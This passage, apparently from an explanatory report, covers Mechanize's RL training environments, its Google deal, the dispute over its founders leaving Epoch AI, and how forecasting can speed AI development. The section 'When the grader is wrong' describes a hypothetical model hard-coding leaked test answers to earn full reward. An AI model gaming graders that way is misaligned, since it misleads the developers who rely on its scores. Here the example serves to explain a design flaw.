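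Mechanize also receives employers' money only indirectly, because employers pay AI developers, who then pay Mechanize. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose AI takes over a tenth of American work, for which employers now pay $1.8 trillion a year, and developers charge a fifth of the old wages. They collect $360 billion. If they spend 5% of that on training environments and Mechanize wins a tenth of the business, it earns $1.8 billion a year. That would be a very large income for a company of about 35 people, but it is one ten-thousandth of the $18 trillion employers pay for all American work. Cheap AI labour might also lead people to buy work that nobody pays for today. Even so, Mechanize's income would depend mainly on its share of developers' budgets.

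### From all work to software

Code suits automatic grading because a computer can run it and check the result. Software work also divides easily into separate tasks, as The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* points out.

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) asked why engineers still had to supervise models closely when the models already did better than most engineers on narrow coding tasks. The founders blamed a lack of suitable data. Text from the internet had been enough to teach models language, but not to make them reliable at long jobs. They compared this to training GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, which would fail no matter how many chips the developer had.

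They proposed to train models first on records of professionals doing the job, then with reinforcement learning in environments that resemble real workplaces. The human examples come first because a model that always fails never earns a reward and so has nothing to learn from. The environments of early 2025 were too crude for the second stage. Many gave the model no internet access, left out basic functions of common office software, or could not simulate a team.

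The founders expected software engineering to be among the first office jobs that AI would partly automate and among the last that it would fully automate. Besides writing code, engineers decide what a program should do, plan features and coordinate with other teams. An AI that could do all of this could do nearly anything a person does at a computer, so the narrower product still served the original aim.

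### One coding task from start to finish

Mechanize compares its tasks to the take-home tests that employers give job applicants. Its guide for recruits, *What working at Mechanize is like*, describes the main parts of a task. The example below is invented and shows how those parts fit together.

An engineer copies the code of a multilingual online shop onto a virtual computer, along with a database of made-up orders. Every attempt at the task starts from an identical copy of this setup. The engineer instructs the model to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet, to follow the shop's coding conventions and to ask the product manager about anything unclear. The model can type commands, edit files, open the shop in a browser and message the product manager, played by another AI model.

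The AI developer then has the model attempt the task several times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. When an attempt ends, the grader runs ten tests that compare the spreadsheet with the correct one. A second AI model reads the code and scores it against a rubric, a written list of what good work should include. Here the reward is

r = 0.8 × share of tests passed + 0.2 × rubric score

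| Attempt | Result | Tests passed | Rubric score | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, with translated text and updated documentation | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | Works, but the new button is always in English | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| C | Gets the totals wrong for discounted orders | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | Does not run | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

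The average reward is 0.6. In a simple version of a common training method, the developer changes the model's parameters in proportion to

Σ (rᵢ − average r) × ∇ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model would produce attempt i, and ∇ log pᵢ is the change to the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The update makes attempts like A and B more likely, C slightly less likely and D much less likely. One update changes very little, so the developer repeats the process with many tasks.

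Pre-training corrects the model at every token, but here the model may work for hours and receive a single number, which applies to everything it did. The update doesn't identify the line of code that broke attempt D. The model can learn which habits help only from many attempts, and only if the grader scores them correctly.

The task must also have the right difficulty. If all four attempts score zero, or all four are perfect, each score equals the average and the update is zero. Mechanize wants tasks that expose a real weakness in the best current models, and it finds that new engineers usually make theirs too easy. It advises taking the first idea and making it ten times harder.

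### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the engineer drops the rubric and leaves the ten tests, with their expected answers, in a folder that the model can read. The task is hard, and three honest attempts pass three, four and five tests. In a fourth, the model passes all ten by writing a program that recognises the test orders and prints the stored answers. No real customer could use this program.

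The rewards are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0, and their average is 0.55. Only the cheating attempt is above the average, so the update makes it more likely and the three honest attempts less likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cheating raises the reward most on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly, which are the tasks Mechanize sets out to build.

A grader can also fail good work. In one of Mechanize's examples, the grader checks the code for a particular name that the instructions never mention. In another, the instructions tell the model to submit its work to the "main branch", the official version of a project. The model copies the project and submits its work to the main branch of the copy, but the grader checks only the original and gives a score of zero. Training on this result would discourage everything the model had done in that attempt, including any good code.

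Mechanize's engineers combine tests and AI graders because each has a weakness. Tests are reliable, but the instructions must spell out everything the tests check, which makes the task less like a real request. An AI grader can judge looser work but may give the same submission different scores. Neither is good at measuring some qualities the founders considered essential, such as whether code is easy to maintain or whether an engineer has avoided a decision that will be hard to reverse. Problems of this kind may not appear until months after the work is graded.

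A typical task takes an engineer about a week, most of it spent checking and correcting the grader. The engineer reads records of many attempts to find out why frontier models fail, and must show that the fault lies with the model. The procedure is sensible, but outsiders can't check how well it works on private tasks. FrontierMath's expert reviewers missed many faulty problems, which is a reason for caution.

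### A GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning

In 2025, reinforcement learning tended to make models very good at the tasks they practised but not much better at others. Erdil and colleagues thought larger and more varied collections of environments would solve this. Another Mechanize essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compares this to an earlier change in language models. Before GPT-3, developers usually gave a model extra training for each job, such as translation. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could attempt many jobs after seeing a few examples in its instructions. The founders hoped that a model trained in enough work environments would likewise adapt to new ones.

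The comparison makes the idea plausible but doesn't show that it will work. Developers could collect GPT-3's training text because people had already written it for other reasons, but someone has to build each environment. If each engineer built one task a week, 30 engineers would make about 1,500 a year. Mechanize has advertised base salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, so each task would cost $6,000 to $8,000 in salary alone. The founders called for many more environments as well as better ones, and building them this way makes it easier to improve quality than to increase volume.

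"Replication training" could make engineers' work more productive. The model has to rebuild an existing program, and the original serves as the answer key, so the engineer doesn't have to define all the correct behaviour by hand. GBA Eval, a coding test that Mechanize released in May 2026, uses a similar exercise. According to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that lets a modern computer run games made for Nintendo's old handheld console. The target is clear because a correct emulator must run the games as the console does.

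Such a task tests whether a model can keep a large project working for many hours, which a short programming puzzle can't. But emulators for the console already exist, some with public source code that a model may have seen in training. The task also leaves out the part of an engineer's job that involves finding out what the customer wants. A good result would therefore be strong evidence of technical skill, but weaker evidence that the model could replace an engineer.

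Mechanize also uses AI to make its tasks. Its engineers write little code and spend most of their time directing coding agents. The company expects to automate more of this process, and it expects the tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers. If AI does most of the work of building environments, Mechanize could produce many more of them, but its customers could too.

### Customers and rivals

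Mechanize sells its environments to what it calls "the leading AI labs", without naming them. It doesn't train models and plans no consumer products. Labs use the tasks to train models or to measure what models can do. To measure fairly, a lab has to keep the tasks it tests on out of training.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that labs should pay more for tasks. If a lab runs 1,000 attempts at a task at $5 each and the grader is faulty, it has wasted $5,000 of compute, however little it paid for the task. It may also have taught the model a bad habit. The argument is reasonable where grading is difficult, though it comes from a company that sells expensive tasks. In mathematics, where a program can often check an answer exactly, cheap tasks may work just as well.

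The labs that buy from Mechanize also compete with it. They have built their own training environments since the first reasoning models, according to The Decoder, and a large lab can hire the same kind of engineer that Mechanize does. Mechanize also competes with bigger suppliers such as Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit large numbers of outside specialists to write and grade training material in many professions. Mechanize has a small staff who work mostly in one office and concentrate on software. This may help with quality, but it leaves the company dependent on a few buyers.

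### The 2026 funding round

On 24 April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Accounts differ on who invested. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* names Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, while SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) names Friedman, Collison and Patel. The second list may repeat the company's earlier backers.

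The $500 million valuation includes the new money, according to Distill Intelligence, so the investors received about 1.8% of the company. What a few people paid for such a small share gives little indication of what a buyer would have paid for the whole company. The round was also small compared with the company's costs. Thirty engineers on a base salary of $300,000 would cost $9 million a year, nearly all of the money raised. Unless Mechanize had other funding, sales must have paid for much of its work, but it has not published its revenue.

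### The deal with Google

On 5 August 2026 Business Insider, citing four people who knew about the talks, reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to evaluate and develop its models, and would receive a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Mechanize would keep ownership of the technology and could license it to others. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) attributes the licence details to only one of the four people.

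Google wanted help with coding, where its Gemini models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It had made similar deals before. In 2024 it rehired a co-founder of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed the company's technology. In July 2025 it hired the founders of the coding company Windsurf and licensed its technology, for a reported $2.4 billion. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) explains that such deals avoid much of the antitrust scrutiny that takeovers attract.

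The $1.5 billion was an estimate, made during negotiations, of the value of the whole arrangement. It could have included licence fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors, so it was neither a price for Mechanize nor a new valuation. It therefore does not show that the company tripled in value from the $500 million figure from April.

Business Insider, citing public postings, reported on 11 September that Google had completed the deal. Simplify's *Junior Software Engineer*, a job listing that includes company news, appears to reproduce the report. According to this text, Besiroglu is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and more than a dozen other former Mechanize employees have joined Google, where most of them work on midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Google and Besiroglu declined to comment, and the final terms were not disclosed.

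Other outlets went further. In the same listing, a MarketBeat article calls the deal an acquisition, but nothing in Business Insider's account supports that. A Startup Fortune article presents the licence as part of the completed deal. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) says the financial terms are now public but gives only the figure from the talks. The staff profiles are good evidence that Google hired the people. A licence is likely, because the parties had discussed one and Google's earlier deals included one, but neither company has confirmed it.

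It is also unclear where Barnett and Erdil now work. 新浪网 reports that Mechanize has lost its founding team, but names only Besiroglu. The August plan to hire "some" of the staff may or may not have included the other two. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support reports that "the founders" joined Google.

Mechanize still exists. Guive Assadi, previously its chief of staff, describes himself on LinkedIn as its chief executive. If the company still had about 35 people before the deal, it lost at least two-fifths of them to Google. The remaining staff can in principle sell to Google's competitors, but those competitors may hesitate to buy because Mechanize's former chief executive and many of its engineers now work for Google.

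The company continued to recruit after the deal. In *Live-streaming GTA VI*, a post that Mechanize sponsored, Hanania advertised jobs for software engineers at $300,000 to $400,000 a year plus bonuses, and for a recruiter at $200,000. He invited readers who cared about "making sure AI goes right" to apply. In May 2025 the founders had said their immediate goal was to remove the shortage of realistic environments and speed up progress towards a fully automated economy.

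## The safety community's charges and the replies

When the three founders announced Mechanize, Epoch reposted the news on X and wished them good luck. The person who started the main forum thread about the company took this as a tacit endorsement. Most other responses from people worried about AI were critical. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the founders' work at Epoch but was "sad to see this". He expected automating most labour to be a huge loss for most people and to contribute directly to runaway AI progress.

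Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Aguirre's post and many others in *You Better Mechanize*. Dyos quotes an X user who called the launch "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on frontier models. The launch showed only what three people planned to do next, so it could not confirm that. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is better evidence for that claim.

Critics made four main charges. They said the founders had used safety money to speed up AI, betrayed people who trusted them, and made it harder for people with different views to work together. They also said Epoch had misled its donors.

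### Safety money and acceleration

Michael Dickens made the first charge on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Barnett had taken money for AI safety and was now, allegedly, using the results to start a company that speeds up AI. Dickens first described the donors as people who wanted to slow AI down. After Leong objected, he changed this to people who wanted to use trends in AI's capabilities to learn how to make it safer.

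The correction weakens the charge considerably. Donors who wanted to slow AI down could say that their money had worked against them, but those who wanted to understand the trends got the research they paid for, whatever the researchers did next. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its grants place it in the second group. Dickens also admitted that he didn't know which results, if any, Mechanize was using.

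Barnett answered that he had never redirected money given for slowing AI, that none of his former donors' money was in the company, and that the company had no financial or operational overlap with his earlier work. As far as he knew, the grant that paid for his job came with no condition about slowing AI. He added that the founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs.

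Leong pointed out that "meaningfully" left a lot open to interpretation. Barnett thought this unfair, since nobody had produced evidence against him. Leong replied that he wasn't accusing Barnett of deliberate vagueness but couldn't tell exactly what Barnett had denied. The wording is loose, and Barnett also limited the denial to use "in any substantial capacity" and to the founders' plans at the time.

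The evidence on funding favours Barnett. Technology investors paid for Mechanize, and no critic has shown that any of Epoch's money went to it. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, said they would stay at Epoch for about a month after announcing their company. That is an ordinary notice period, but it means Barnett's statement about overlap describes his own case better than theirs.

There is also little sign that Mechanize reused Epoch's tools. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company would have to pay Epoch for its benchmarks. Epoch could not share the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark without OpenAI's written permission. Those problems also test mathematics, while Mechanize sells programming tasks. Epoch's data on compute is public, so Mechanize's founders could use it on the same terms as anyone else.

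The charge is more convincing when applied to ideas, because Epoch's donors paid for some of the thinking behind the company. Dickens thought Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had probably played a part in the decision to start it. Barnett's announcement supports this. It described Mechanize as a big bet that most of AI's value will come from broad automation, a view he and Erdil had defended in an essay published through Epoch a month earlier.

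One forum participant went further and wrote that the founders were "basically" taking Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea. Another asked what "basically" meant here. The word blurs the difference between diverting a grant and learning from the work it funded. Epoch published the essay openly, so its donors and Mechanize's future competitors could read it too, and people who change jobs normally take their knowledge with them. Safety funding helped the founders develop their ideas and skills, but there is no evidence that they diverted it.

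### Betrayal

Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement by asking how he could do this and telling him, "You are a traitor," according to Dyos. Barnett complained on the forum that a prominent member of the effective altruism community had also called him a "sellout and traitor", and other participants identified that person as Elmore.

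Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called Elmore's post unreasonable. As far as he could tell, the founders had gained nothing improper from Epoch's donors, only less tangible things such as skills and reputation, and he saw no betrayal of the donors' trust. He thought people with different but overlapping values had made a mutually beneficial trade, and that the community should be able to make such trades. Marcus Abramovitch, who had invested in Mechanize, agreed with Nanda on nearly everything.

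Erich Grunewald looked up "sellout" and "traitor" in a dictionary. A sellout betrays his own principles for convenience, but Barnett evidently believed that his company would do good. A traitor is gravely disloyal to someone or something. Grunewald did not think Barnett had been disloyal to effective altruism, whose principles Barnett still endorsed, or to the cause of AI safety, whose main arguments Barnett had openly disputed. Grunewald was less sure about the community, because many people had regarded Epoch as a safety organisation and its staff as members. He still thought it wrong to call someone disloyal for reaching an unorthodox but reasonable conclusion and acting on it.

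Another commenter made the point about openness more strongly, saying that Barnett had spent at least two and a half years arguing publicly and in great detail against slowing AI down, so nobody who read him could have counted him as an ally on that question.

It is not entirely clear whether the founders held their present views before starting the company. In an exchange on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher's page on LessWrong, one participant thought they had held similar views long before. A reply cited a comment Barnett had written about two years earlier, which made much the same prediction about AI's future but differed on how good that future would be and what to do about it. This change doesn't show that money or ambition caused it, but readers may not have been able to fully predict Barnett's present views from his earlier posts.

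The case against Besiroglu is different because he co-founded Epoch, was its associate director, and helped run it while it raised money from people worried about AI. Barnett and Erdil were employees hired to do research. Dickens made the same distinction and concluded that Besiroglu had behaved badly, but he wasn't sure Barnett had.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, at first complained that people who measured AI for the public good were now using that work to speed it up. After talking with Besiroglu, Ngo reported that Besiroglu did not accept that Mechanize's founders had been part of the safety community. Tao Lin, who had spoken with all three founders over several years, supported this. He recalled that they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration, and he did not feel betrayed. Ngo accepted that the founders were a less typical example than he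 had thought, but maintained that they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to stand.

Habryka disagreed with Lin. He thought the Epoch team had clearly presented safety as a priority online, and he cited a January 2025 statement that AI risks deserved serious attention and preparation. But Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that statement, and he stayed at Epoch. It is evidence of how he presented himself, but much weaker evidence of what Besiroglu, Barnett or Erdil had led anyone to expect.

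### An obligation that expires

Barnett argued that it would be absurd if accepting a salary from a charity bound him permanently to its donors' views. People change jobs and change their minds, and grants last for a limited time.

One forum commenter replied that a temporary obligation would serve the critics just as well as a lifelong one. Many governments restrict the work that officials can do for a set period after they leave. These rules are meant to prevent both abuse and the appearance of it, since either reduces public trust. The safety community can't make such rules legally binding, but it can criticise people who break them.

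The commenter gave the example of a new lawyer who spends several years at an environmental group, gaining skills and a reputation at its expense, then goes straight to a lucrative job with a timber company. The commenter would consider this lawyer something of a traitor, even if no grant or contract had forbidden the move. The commenter would probably have cleared Barnett of betrayal, but while warning others not to conclude that such unwritten obligations never exist.

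The idea of a temporary obligation answers Barnett's objection, but the example fits Epoch poorly. An environmental lawyer has taken a side against the timber company, while Epoch's researchers were more like surveyors paid by an environmental foundation to count trees. If a surveyor leaves to work for the timber company, the foundation may be disappointed, but it still has its survey, and the surveyor never promised to protect the forest. This defense is weaker for Besiroglu, who helped found Epoch and knew why its funders wanted the research.

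If the standard is the appearance of impropriety, the critics have a reasonable complaint against all three founders. Mechanize's business was close to their research on automation, and there was little or no gap between the two jobs. But the critics were applying an unwritten rule that Nanda, Lin and others in or near the same community didn't recognise. That makes it hard to say that the founders knowingly broke it, and "traitor" is far too strong a word for what they did.

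### Damage to shared trust

Leong called the move "a massive burning of the commons". The commons here is trust, a shared resource that one user can spoil for the rest. A forecasting organisation makes fewer biased predictions if some of its staff doubt that AI is dangerous, and it learns more if outsiders talk to its staff freely. Both depend on people trusting the doubters not to use what they learn to profit from speeding AI up. Once three colleagues have used it that way, other organisations may avoid hiring doubters, and outsiders may say less.

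Barnett's replies about grants and tools don't answer this charge, because a person can make others more guarded without breaking any agreement.

Yarrow Bouchard objected that Leong wanted two incompatible things. In Bouchard's view, someone who thinks advanced AI is far off and not especially dangerous may sincerely regard an automation company as harmless or good, and an organisation that hires such people must accept that some will act on their beliefs. If it hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon, its forecasts will repeat what its staff already believed. David Mathers replied that expecting advanced AI to take a long time and thinking it safe don't always go together. Some people expect it to take a long time but still think it very risky, and others, including Mathers, think the risk is low but too serious to increase.

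Bouchard's objection is a good one against a demand for agreement, but Leong was asking only for restraint. A researcher can doubt the danger and still avoid acting on those doubts in ways that would alarm colleagues. But doubters give up the most by showing restraint. A pessimist who stays at a nonprofit gives up little that he wants to do, while an optimist may give up a company worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

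Another participant saw a further problem in that difference. If optimists can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, their opinions become less reliable, even when they are honest. Some critics suspected that money had influenced the founders in this way, though one admitted having no way to know. Pessimists can face a similar pressure if their salaries come from donors who share their fears, so the argument is no reason to trust only one side.

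Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, found it implausible that Mechanize was the best way to do good, even for someone with roughly the founders' views. He thought they could probably have found something more effective and should have given some weight to cooperating with people who disagreed. This criticism is more useful than the suspicion about money because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. Barnett's reply that faster AI is good for the world doesn't fully answer it, because a project can do some good and still be a poor choice if it makes other people less willing to cooperate.

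Leong also predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money, because he thought the case that its work did more good than harm was now weaker. But Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, awarded it another $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, nearly as much as all its earlier grants to Epoch combined. Damage to trust is still plausible, since other donors may be less willing to give, and the grant doesn't show whether researchers now speak less openly with Epoch's staff.

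### Epoch and its donors

The charge that Epoch misled donors combines two claims: that it misdescribed itself when it asked for money, and that it changed afterwards. Dickens thought Epoch's founders had either misrepresented themselves or hired carelessly, and considered the first more likely. Others replied that readers had assumed too much about a group whose work was useful both to people who feared AI and to people who wanted more of it.

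Epoch gave them some reason for that assumption by asking for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 and advertising jobs there as late as December 2024. But it had described its purpose as forecasting and had never promised to slow AI down. No one in the dispute cited a false statement by Epoch to a donor. The evidence for misrepresentation is therefore weak, although Epoch could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by stating its neutrality before June 2025.

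The evidence that Sevilla's own opinions changed is stronger. In the forum thread about Mechanize, he said that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and that he had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and found it time-consuming to announce every change.

On X he went further, saying he supported faster AI development on balance so that people could benefit from it earlier. He wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but he was worried about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. He had called slowing AI development a mistake in January, the same month as the statement Habryka quoted. The two statements are compatible, since a person can take a risk seriously and still think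 delay is a bad response to it.

Sevilla stressed that these were his personal views and that Epoch's staff held a range of opinions, which he thought important for working out what will happen. He was not leaving for Mechanize. His assurance doesn't settle the matter, because a director's opinions can still influence which questions an institute studies. It is more reassuring that others who reject his outlook, such as the AI Futures Project, use Epoch's figures.

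#### Whether to return the money

One commenter asked whether such a change could oblige Epoch to return money. Epoch had raised funds in early 2023 for a period that ran to September 2025. Its description of itself might have been accurate then but out of date by the time it spent the money. If a donor would have refused to make a long grant had they known how the organisation would change, it might have a moral duty to return what was left or pass it on to another charity.

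The commenter compared this with a progressive campaign group that adopts a moderate left-wing position, and argued that such a group should not use progressives' donations to promote its new position. But the commenter also thought that Epoch's shift was smaller, and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Someone else asked how far this argument would extend. It might also require 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that had recently decided to focus on AI, to repay donors who cared more about other causes.

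Most of Epoch's money came from Open Philanthropy, which kept funding Epoch after Mechanize launched and so is unlikely to have wanted a refund. The case for a refund is stronger for smaller donors who gave because they thought of Epoch as a safety organisation, and who had less chance to question its staff. Even they would need to show that Epoch's work had changed, and not only its director's opinions.

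#### Sevilla's reasons for wanting AI sooner

Sevilla caused a separate quarrel by writing that he "selfishly" cared about AI benefiting his friends, his family and himself. He wrote that it might matter a great deal to some of his older relatives whether rapid growth came in 10 years or 20. Critics answered that effective altruists are supposed to count everyone's welfare equally. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime member of the movement, doubted that many effective altruists had ever meant this to exclude caring more about the people they love.

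A commenter named Jason argued that a stricter rule applies at work, so a politician may favour her mother in private life but not when she votes on a law. Another participant replied that Epoch could not help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else alive, so the choice was between present and future people. This reply is mostly right, though Jason was also right that older people have more reason than the young to accept risk in return for speed.

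Sevilla said he would not wait 100 years for AI even if the delay cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if the delay cut the risk a hundredfold. He added that he didn't think anyone actually faced such a choice.

Suppose that the bad outcome is everyone's death and that advanced AI would otherwise prevent half of all deaths. Over a century, nearly all of the 8 billion people now alive would die, so the delay would cost about 4 billion of their lives. It would save, on average,

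(0.15 − 0.01) × 8 billion ≈ 1.1 billion

Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore refuse, as Sevilla did. But a hundredfold reduction, from 15% to 0.15%, would save about 1.2 billion people, hardly more than the first offer. Sevilla was willing to consider it, so he wasn't relying on this count alone. Someone who gives future generations equal weight, as many of Epoch's critics do, would accept either offer. Because the disagreement is about values as well as evidence, better forecasts would not remove it.

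### Broken obligation or harmful project

Several participants noticed that the argument about loyalty kept turning into an argument about AI. One observed that a person could betray the community while trying to slow AI down, for example by breaking a promise to donors. If the founders had used their reputations to start a campaign for a pause, the same critics probably would not have called them traitors, which suggests that much of the anger was about the company's aim.

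The defence can make the same mistake, because sincerity and long-held public views are good answers to the charge of betrayal but don't make a harmful project less harmful. Barnett described the dispute as a measured, academic disagreement that the community had met with hostility because it treated slowing AI as sacred. A critic replied that Barnett was no longer just writing posts but had started a company. The founders' November 2025 essay concentrates on the danger. In it, they complained that the safety community had no standard argument they could answer, which is fair, since their critics feared several different things.

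The fear of a sudden jump in AI's abilities depends heavily on timing, which Zvi considered the central disagreement. The founders did not expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, before about 2045. If they are right, automating ordinary work could benefit people for many years first, but if superintelligence comes much sooner, the same effort leaves less time to prepare. Zvi called the kind of training data Mechanize planned a clear case of dual use, because data that teaches a model to do office jobs could also make it more generally intelligent.

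Besiroglu conceded part of this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. By Zvi's account, Besiroglu accepted that an intelligence explosion would be quite likely if AI able to do all human work arrived in 2027, because that would mean progress needed less compute than he thought. The founders also said they were unsure whether speeding up AI made good outcomes more or less likely, though Barnett had sounded more confident on the forum. Uncertainty is a weak basis for a company that aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible, unless one gives most of the weight to the benefits for people alive today, as Besiroglu and Erdil were inclined to do.

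Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, at first welcomed Mechanize because he preferred specialised AI to a race for general superintelligence and thought the company was a step towards it. Ngo answered that its announcement described one of the least specialised products he had heard a company pitch. Mechanize wanted AI to complete long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change its priorities when something went wrong. An AI that could do all of this would be useful in almost any job, including AI research. Ngo's argument was stronger, and the company's later focus on software engineering narrowed the range of jobs without making its work safer in the sense Ó hÉigeartaigh had meant.

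Other critics were more concerned about people losing their income and influence. Kulveit thought that pursuing full automation "as soon as possible" without a plan for gradual disempowerment was as reckless as pursuing superintelligence without a plan for alignment. Erdil said on the podcast that he expected wages to rise at first and eventually fall, after which people could live on their capital. Besiroglu, quoted by Dyos, similarly said that people also receive rents, dividends and government welfare.

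Zvi doubted that people could keep their property in an economy where AI controlled most of the resources. One reason, given by a forum commenter, is that people with power usually trade with others because their labour is useful. If nobody needs that labour, taking their land and capital may become more attractive than trading with them. The founders' answer is also incomplete because most people own too little to live on. They would depend on governments to tax and redistribute the new wealth, and governments would have less time to arrange this if automation arrived sooner.

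A commenter thought the reaction to Mechanize was excessive because many startups announce enormous ambitions and most fail, and because much larger companies were already trying to automate work. Aguirre had also noted the larger companies' efforts, but as a reason to regret that the founders were joining in. Mechanize has not automated the economy, but Google valued the skills of its employees enough to hire more than a dozen of them.

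## How forecasting work can speed up AI development

The dispute over Mechanize was mostly about people who left Epoch, but a forecasting institute can speed up AI development even if nobody leaves, because developers and investors read its work too. Epoch could have helped them through its published trends, technical findings and benchmarks, and through its staff's skills and changing opinions.

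A rough yardstick makes these effects easier to compare. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with p% more compute than it would otherwise have had is ahead of schedule by

t = 365 × ln(1 + p/100) / ln 5 days

One per cent more compute brings AI development forward by 2.3 days, and 10% more brings it forward by about three weeks. Gaining three months takes roughly 50% more. This measure leaves out methods and data, so it can't be used to predict when any particular ability will arrive, but it shows that a small influence on spending barely changes the timing.

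### Published trends that attract investment

Epoch has reported that training compute has grown steadily for years and that power and chip supplies could support more growth until 2030. Both findings give investors reason to expect larger models and to pay for them. Potlogea and Ho came closer to recommending investment when they treated the results of Epoch's GATE model as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI.

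At least one large investor, the hedge fund Bridgewater, has paid for Epoch's advice. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations in 2025 and 2026 for the fund's Bridgewater AIA Labs. The entry doesn't show how Bridgewater used the advice. A hedge fund can use a forecast to buy AI shares, avoid them or bet against them, and buying existing shares doesn't directly give a developer new money. No public record shows an investor funding an AI developer because of an Epoch figure.

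Epoch AI counted nearly half a million website views for its short data notes and newsletter essays, with a total reading time of almost 5,000 hours, or about 36 seconds per view. These figures don't measure how many readers had money to invest.

The companies that spend the most on compute need Epoch's trend lines least, because they run their own scaling experiments and know what their customers pay. OpenAI also published an analysis of compute growth years before Epoch existed.

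In an article for Epoch's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. If Epoch's publications nevertheless raised developers' compute budgets by 0.1%, OpenAI's part of the increase would be $19 million. By the yardstick, this would speed up AI development by between five and six hours. A government or a new investor without private data might rely on Epoch more, but would have to supply a substantial part of the world's AI compute for the effect to reach even a few weeks.

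### Findings that developers can apply

Some of Epoch's research, such as its Chinchilla replication, could help a developer train models with less compute. According to the corrected formula, a developer who followed DeepMind's published constants at Chinchilla's scale would need about 17% more compute to reach the same error. Avoiding that mistake would be worth about five weeks. But DeepMind had not followed those constants itself, so the correction saved compute only if some other developer had.

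The newsletter article on RL environments is a newer example. Barber, a guest author, and Denain, who works at Epoch, gathered information from 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model completes at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Two founders of supply companies said that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence.

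A new developer could use the article's information to avoid useless tasks and bargain with suppliers. The leading developers would gain less, since some of the information came from their own employees. The article is therefore more likely to help smaller companies catch up than to advance the best models.

Google DeepMind has paid Epoch for evaluations and a joint report, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. These contracts show that developers want outside measurement and forecasts, but there is no public record of a developer changing its training methods because of an Epoch finding. Large labs also have better data on most of the questions Epoch studies. They know exactly how much compute their models took and which experiments failed, while Epoch has to estimate compute from outside and rarely learns about failed experiments.

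### Benchmarks that become targets

A benchmark question and an RL task have the same basic parts, an instruction and a grader. According to Barber and Denain, labs can use one environment to train a model, to test it or to produce good examples for another model to copy. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for testing by ten or twenty to one. A benchmark is therefore also possible training material for any developer with access to it.

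OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, but the benchmark is small. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. At that rate, training on all 300 problems OpenAI commissioned would take $720,000 of compute, or about 0.004% of its projected research compute for 2026. Even if OpenAI had trained on them, the direct effect on its models' general abilities would probably have been slight.

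A benchmark can have a larger effect when developers use it to guide their research, and public records attract attention and effort. OpenAI cited FrontierMath scores when it announced both o3 and GPT-6 Astra. But a target can redirect effort without increasing progress overall. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than some other tasks do. Since developers had many other difficult tests, FrontierMath probably brought forward mathematical skill more than automated office work.

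Epoch AI has promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by letting any company pay to use them. This policy prevents one company from gaining a private advantage and makes scores easier to compare. It doesn't address the concern that benchmarks speed up AI development, because every developer can use them to choose between experimental models.

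### Staff who leave with skills and contacts

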